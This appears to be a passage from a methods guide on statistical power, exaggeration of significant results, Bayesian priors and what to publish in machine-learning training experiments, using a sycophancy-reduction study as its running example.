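A small experiment can detect a small effect only when chance makes the effect look large. With five separate runs per condition and a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. The t-test requires a difference of more than 2.31 standard errors, or about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 2 points, a significant estimate will usually be more than twice the true effect.

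The exact threshold varies because each experiment estimates its own noise, and the figures below account for this. The last two columns cover only significant results in the right direction.

| Design | True effect (points) | Power | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 separate runs per condition | 2 | 15% | 4.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 separate runs per condition | 4 | 46% | 5.4 | 1.4 times |
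| 12 pairs, seed correlation of zero | 2 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.6 times |
| 12 pairs, seed correlation of zero | 4 | 84% | 4.3 | 1.1 times |

In the first row, about one in 80 significant results has the wrong sign. Each experiment is unbiased, so if 100 teams ran it and published every result, their estimates would average 2 points. The published average is exaggerated when journals, or the teams themselves, keep only the significant results. A later team that plans its experiment around a published 4.6-point effect will train far too few models to detect the real 2-point effect.

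### Power in language research

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined how common low statistical power was in research on language models. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and predicted the size of each improvement from the other comparisons. By their estimate, only 46% had at least 80% power. On one test with 1,725 items, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points.

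Human ratings had the same weakness. At one leading conference in 2019, the most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. With typical variation between raters, that design had too little power unless one model led by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One worked example compares two models on 500 items. The models agree on 90% of them, and one is truly 2 points better. The test has about 25% power, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1.

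These calculations account for variation from the choice of test items for already trained models. Card and colleagues left out variation between training runs because too few papers reported it. A test of whether one training method beats another has to account for that variation too, so it would have even less power.

Surveys of seed reporting since then have found mixed results. Of the 85 articles Bethard checked, 24 used a single fixed seed. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers on graph-structured data reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, and has stayed there. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, checked 55 papers on systems that chain several language-model steps together. Three quarters didn't report their randomness controls, such as seeds and the number of runs, though this survey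 covered evaluation rather than training. None of these surveys measured how many papers had enough training runs to detect the effects they claimed.

### A Bayesian analysis

The team can use a *Bayesian analysis* to estimate how likely it is that the corrections reduce sycophancy by at least 4 points. P-values and confidence intervals don't give this probability. The analysis requires a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the team believes about the effect before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to produce an updated distribution, the *posterior*.

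The team's prior is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. It treats help and harm as equally likely and gives about a 5% chance to effects larger than 8 points in either direction. If the prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the experiment gives an estimate x with standard error s, the posterior mean is

(x/s² + m₀/s₀²) / (1/s² + 1/s₀²),

and the posterior variance is 1/(1/s² + 1/s₀²). For the clear result, the posterior mean is 4.7 points and the standard deviation is 0.96. The probability that the drop is at least 4 points is 77%. This formula treats the standard error as known, so the posterior is slightly too narrow. A full analysis would also put a prior on the noise.

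The main objection is that different priors give different answers, and with few runs the difference can be large. The inconclusive result, with an estimate of 2 points and a standard error of 1.36, is an example.

| Prior for the drop | Posterior mean (points) | 95% range (points) | Chance of any drop | Chance of a drop above 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's prior: mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 1.8 | −0.7 to 4.3 | 92% | 4% |
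| Sceptical: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.7 | −0.9 to 2.3 | 81% | Below 0.1% |
| Optimistic: mean 4, standard deviation 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 to 4.8 | 99% | 11% |

A common Bayesian counterpart to equivalence testing is to check whether at least 95% of the posterior lies within the margin. Under the team's prior, 96% of it lies between −4 and +4, so the team could declare the effect negligible. The team could not do so under the optimistic prior or with the equivalence test.

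The objection is serious, but a sensible prior can also correct an exaggerated estimate. Suppose five runs per condition give a significant estimate of 4.6 points, and experience suggests that changes of this kind usually have effects of about 2 points in either direction. A prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 reduces the estimate to 2.4, which removes most of the exaggeration. The team writes its prior into the plan, reports the results under all three priors, and keeps the paired t-test as its main analysis.

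### When no affordable design has enough power

A team with 100 GPU-hours instead of 240 could train only five runs per condition and would probably miss a 4-point effect. One option is to test a stronger change, such as correcting all of the labels instead of the quarter originally planned.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows that a large effect can be detected with few runs. It compared models trained against a flawed answer key, written by a language model, with models trained against a correct one. Across six seeds, the models trained on the flawed key gave valid answers 69 to 76% of the time, compared with 90 to 91% for those trained on the correct key. The paper discloses that the study began with three seeds and added three more because a test on three could not reach significance. Adding them was harmless for such a test because the first three seeds could not have produced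 a false positive. But a large effect from a strong change shows only that the cause can matter, and a milder version of the change may have a much smaller effect.

Another option is to *measure a different outcome*. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* estimates that detecting a difference of 0.5 in one fairness measure takes three seeds for gender and 94 for accent, which it calls "more than anyone will train". But switching from accent to gender would change the question, so it is usually better to look for a more precise measure of the same behaviour.

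The new measure must also respond to the change. For Reveron-Fonseca's agents, detecting a 5-point gap took 43 seeds with final success and only nine with average success over training. But the measured gap was 25.1 points in final success and 5.8 points in the training average, so detecting it would take about two seeds with final success and seven with the average.

Several teams can also *pool their runs*. Three teams with five runs per condition each could together detect an effect as small as about 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for one team alone. They would need to use the same recipe, test and grader. Each team should calculate the difference between its own conditions before they average the three results, so that differences between laboratories cancel. They must also agree to include every team's result, because if only teams with significant results contributed, the pooled estimate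 would be precise but too large.

The last option is to run the small experiment and *report the interval as exploratory*. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trained each version of an image detector with four matched seeds. It published all four scores and explained that an interval excluding zero showed only that those runs agreed. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which studies models trained on their own answers, reported the spread of three seeds instead of a pooled p-value. With one method, accuracy rose by 4 points on the first seed but fell by 2.8 and 1 points on the other two, so the first seed alone would have suggested that the method worked.

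With a single run per condition, researchers can still describe the two models they trained. Verma accepts single runs for measuring one trained system with little internal variation, but not for measuring differences between training recipes.

### What to publish

The team should publish enough for someone else to repeat the analysis or plan the next experiment.

| Item | What the team publishes |
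|---|---|
| Plan | The dated original, with every later change and its reason |
| Scores | All 24 run scores, and the grade of each of the 48,000 answers |
| Seeds | Seeds 1 to 12, with a list of what each one controls and what stays fixed |
| Failures | Every crash, collapse and repeated run, including those left out of the analysis |
| Noise | Standard deviations of 3.2 points (original labels), 3.0 (corrected labels) and 3.4 (paired drops), and a seed correlation of 0.39 |
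| Compute | 240 GPU-hours, the GPU model, and any extra hours spent on failed runs |

The seed correlation is especially useful to other teams because few papers report one. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.79, but several teams' estimates could be combined.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) is a good example of most of this. It used five fine-tuning seeds per condition and specifies that the seed set the adapter's starting weights and the data order, while the training data stayed the same. It gives t-based intervals across seeds and lists about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed, which took roughly 518 GPU-hours. Reveron-Fonseca also reported two interrupted runs, explained why each stopped, and published the saved weights of every run.

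Error bars need a label, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist to state which source of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Error bars based only on test questions leave out the variance from training, which was about twice the variance from test questions in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study. When the compute budget doesn't allow repeated runs, authors can say so, as *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) does in its answer to the checklist.

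The plan also needs to justify the number of runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests either doing a power analysis or adding runs until the summary statistics stabilize. If researchers watch the difference between conditions as they add runs, they are taking unplanned looks at the result, so the team publishes the power calculation it made before training.
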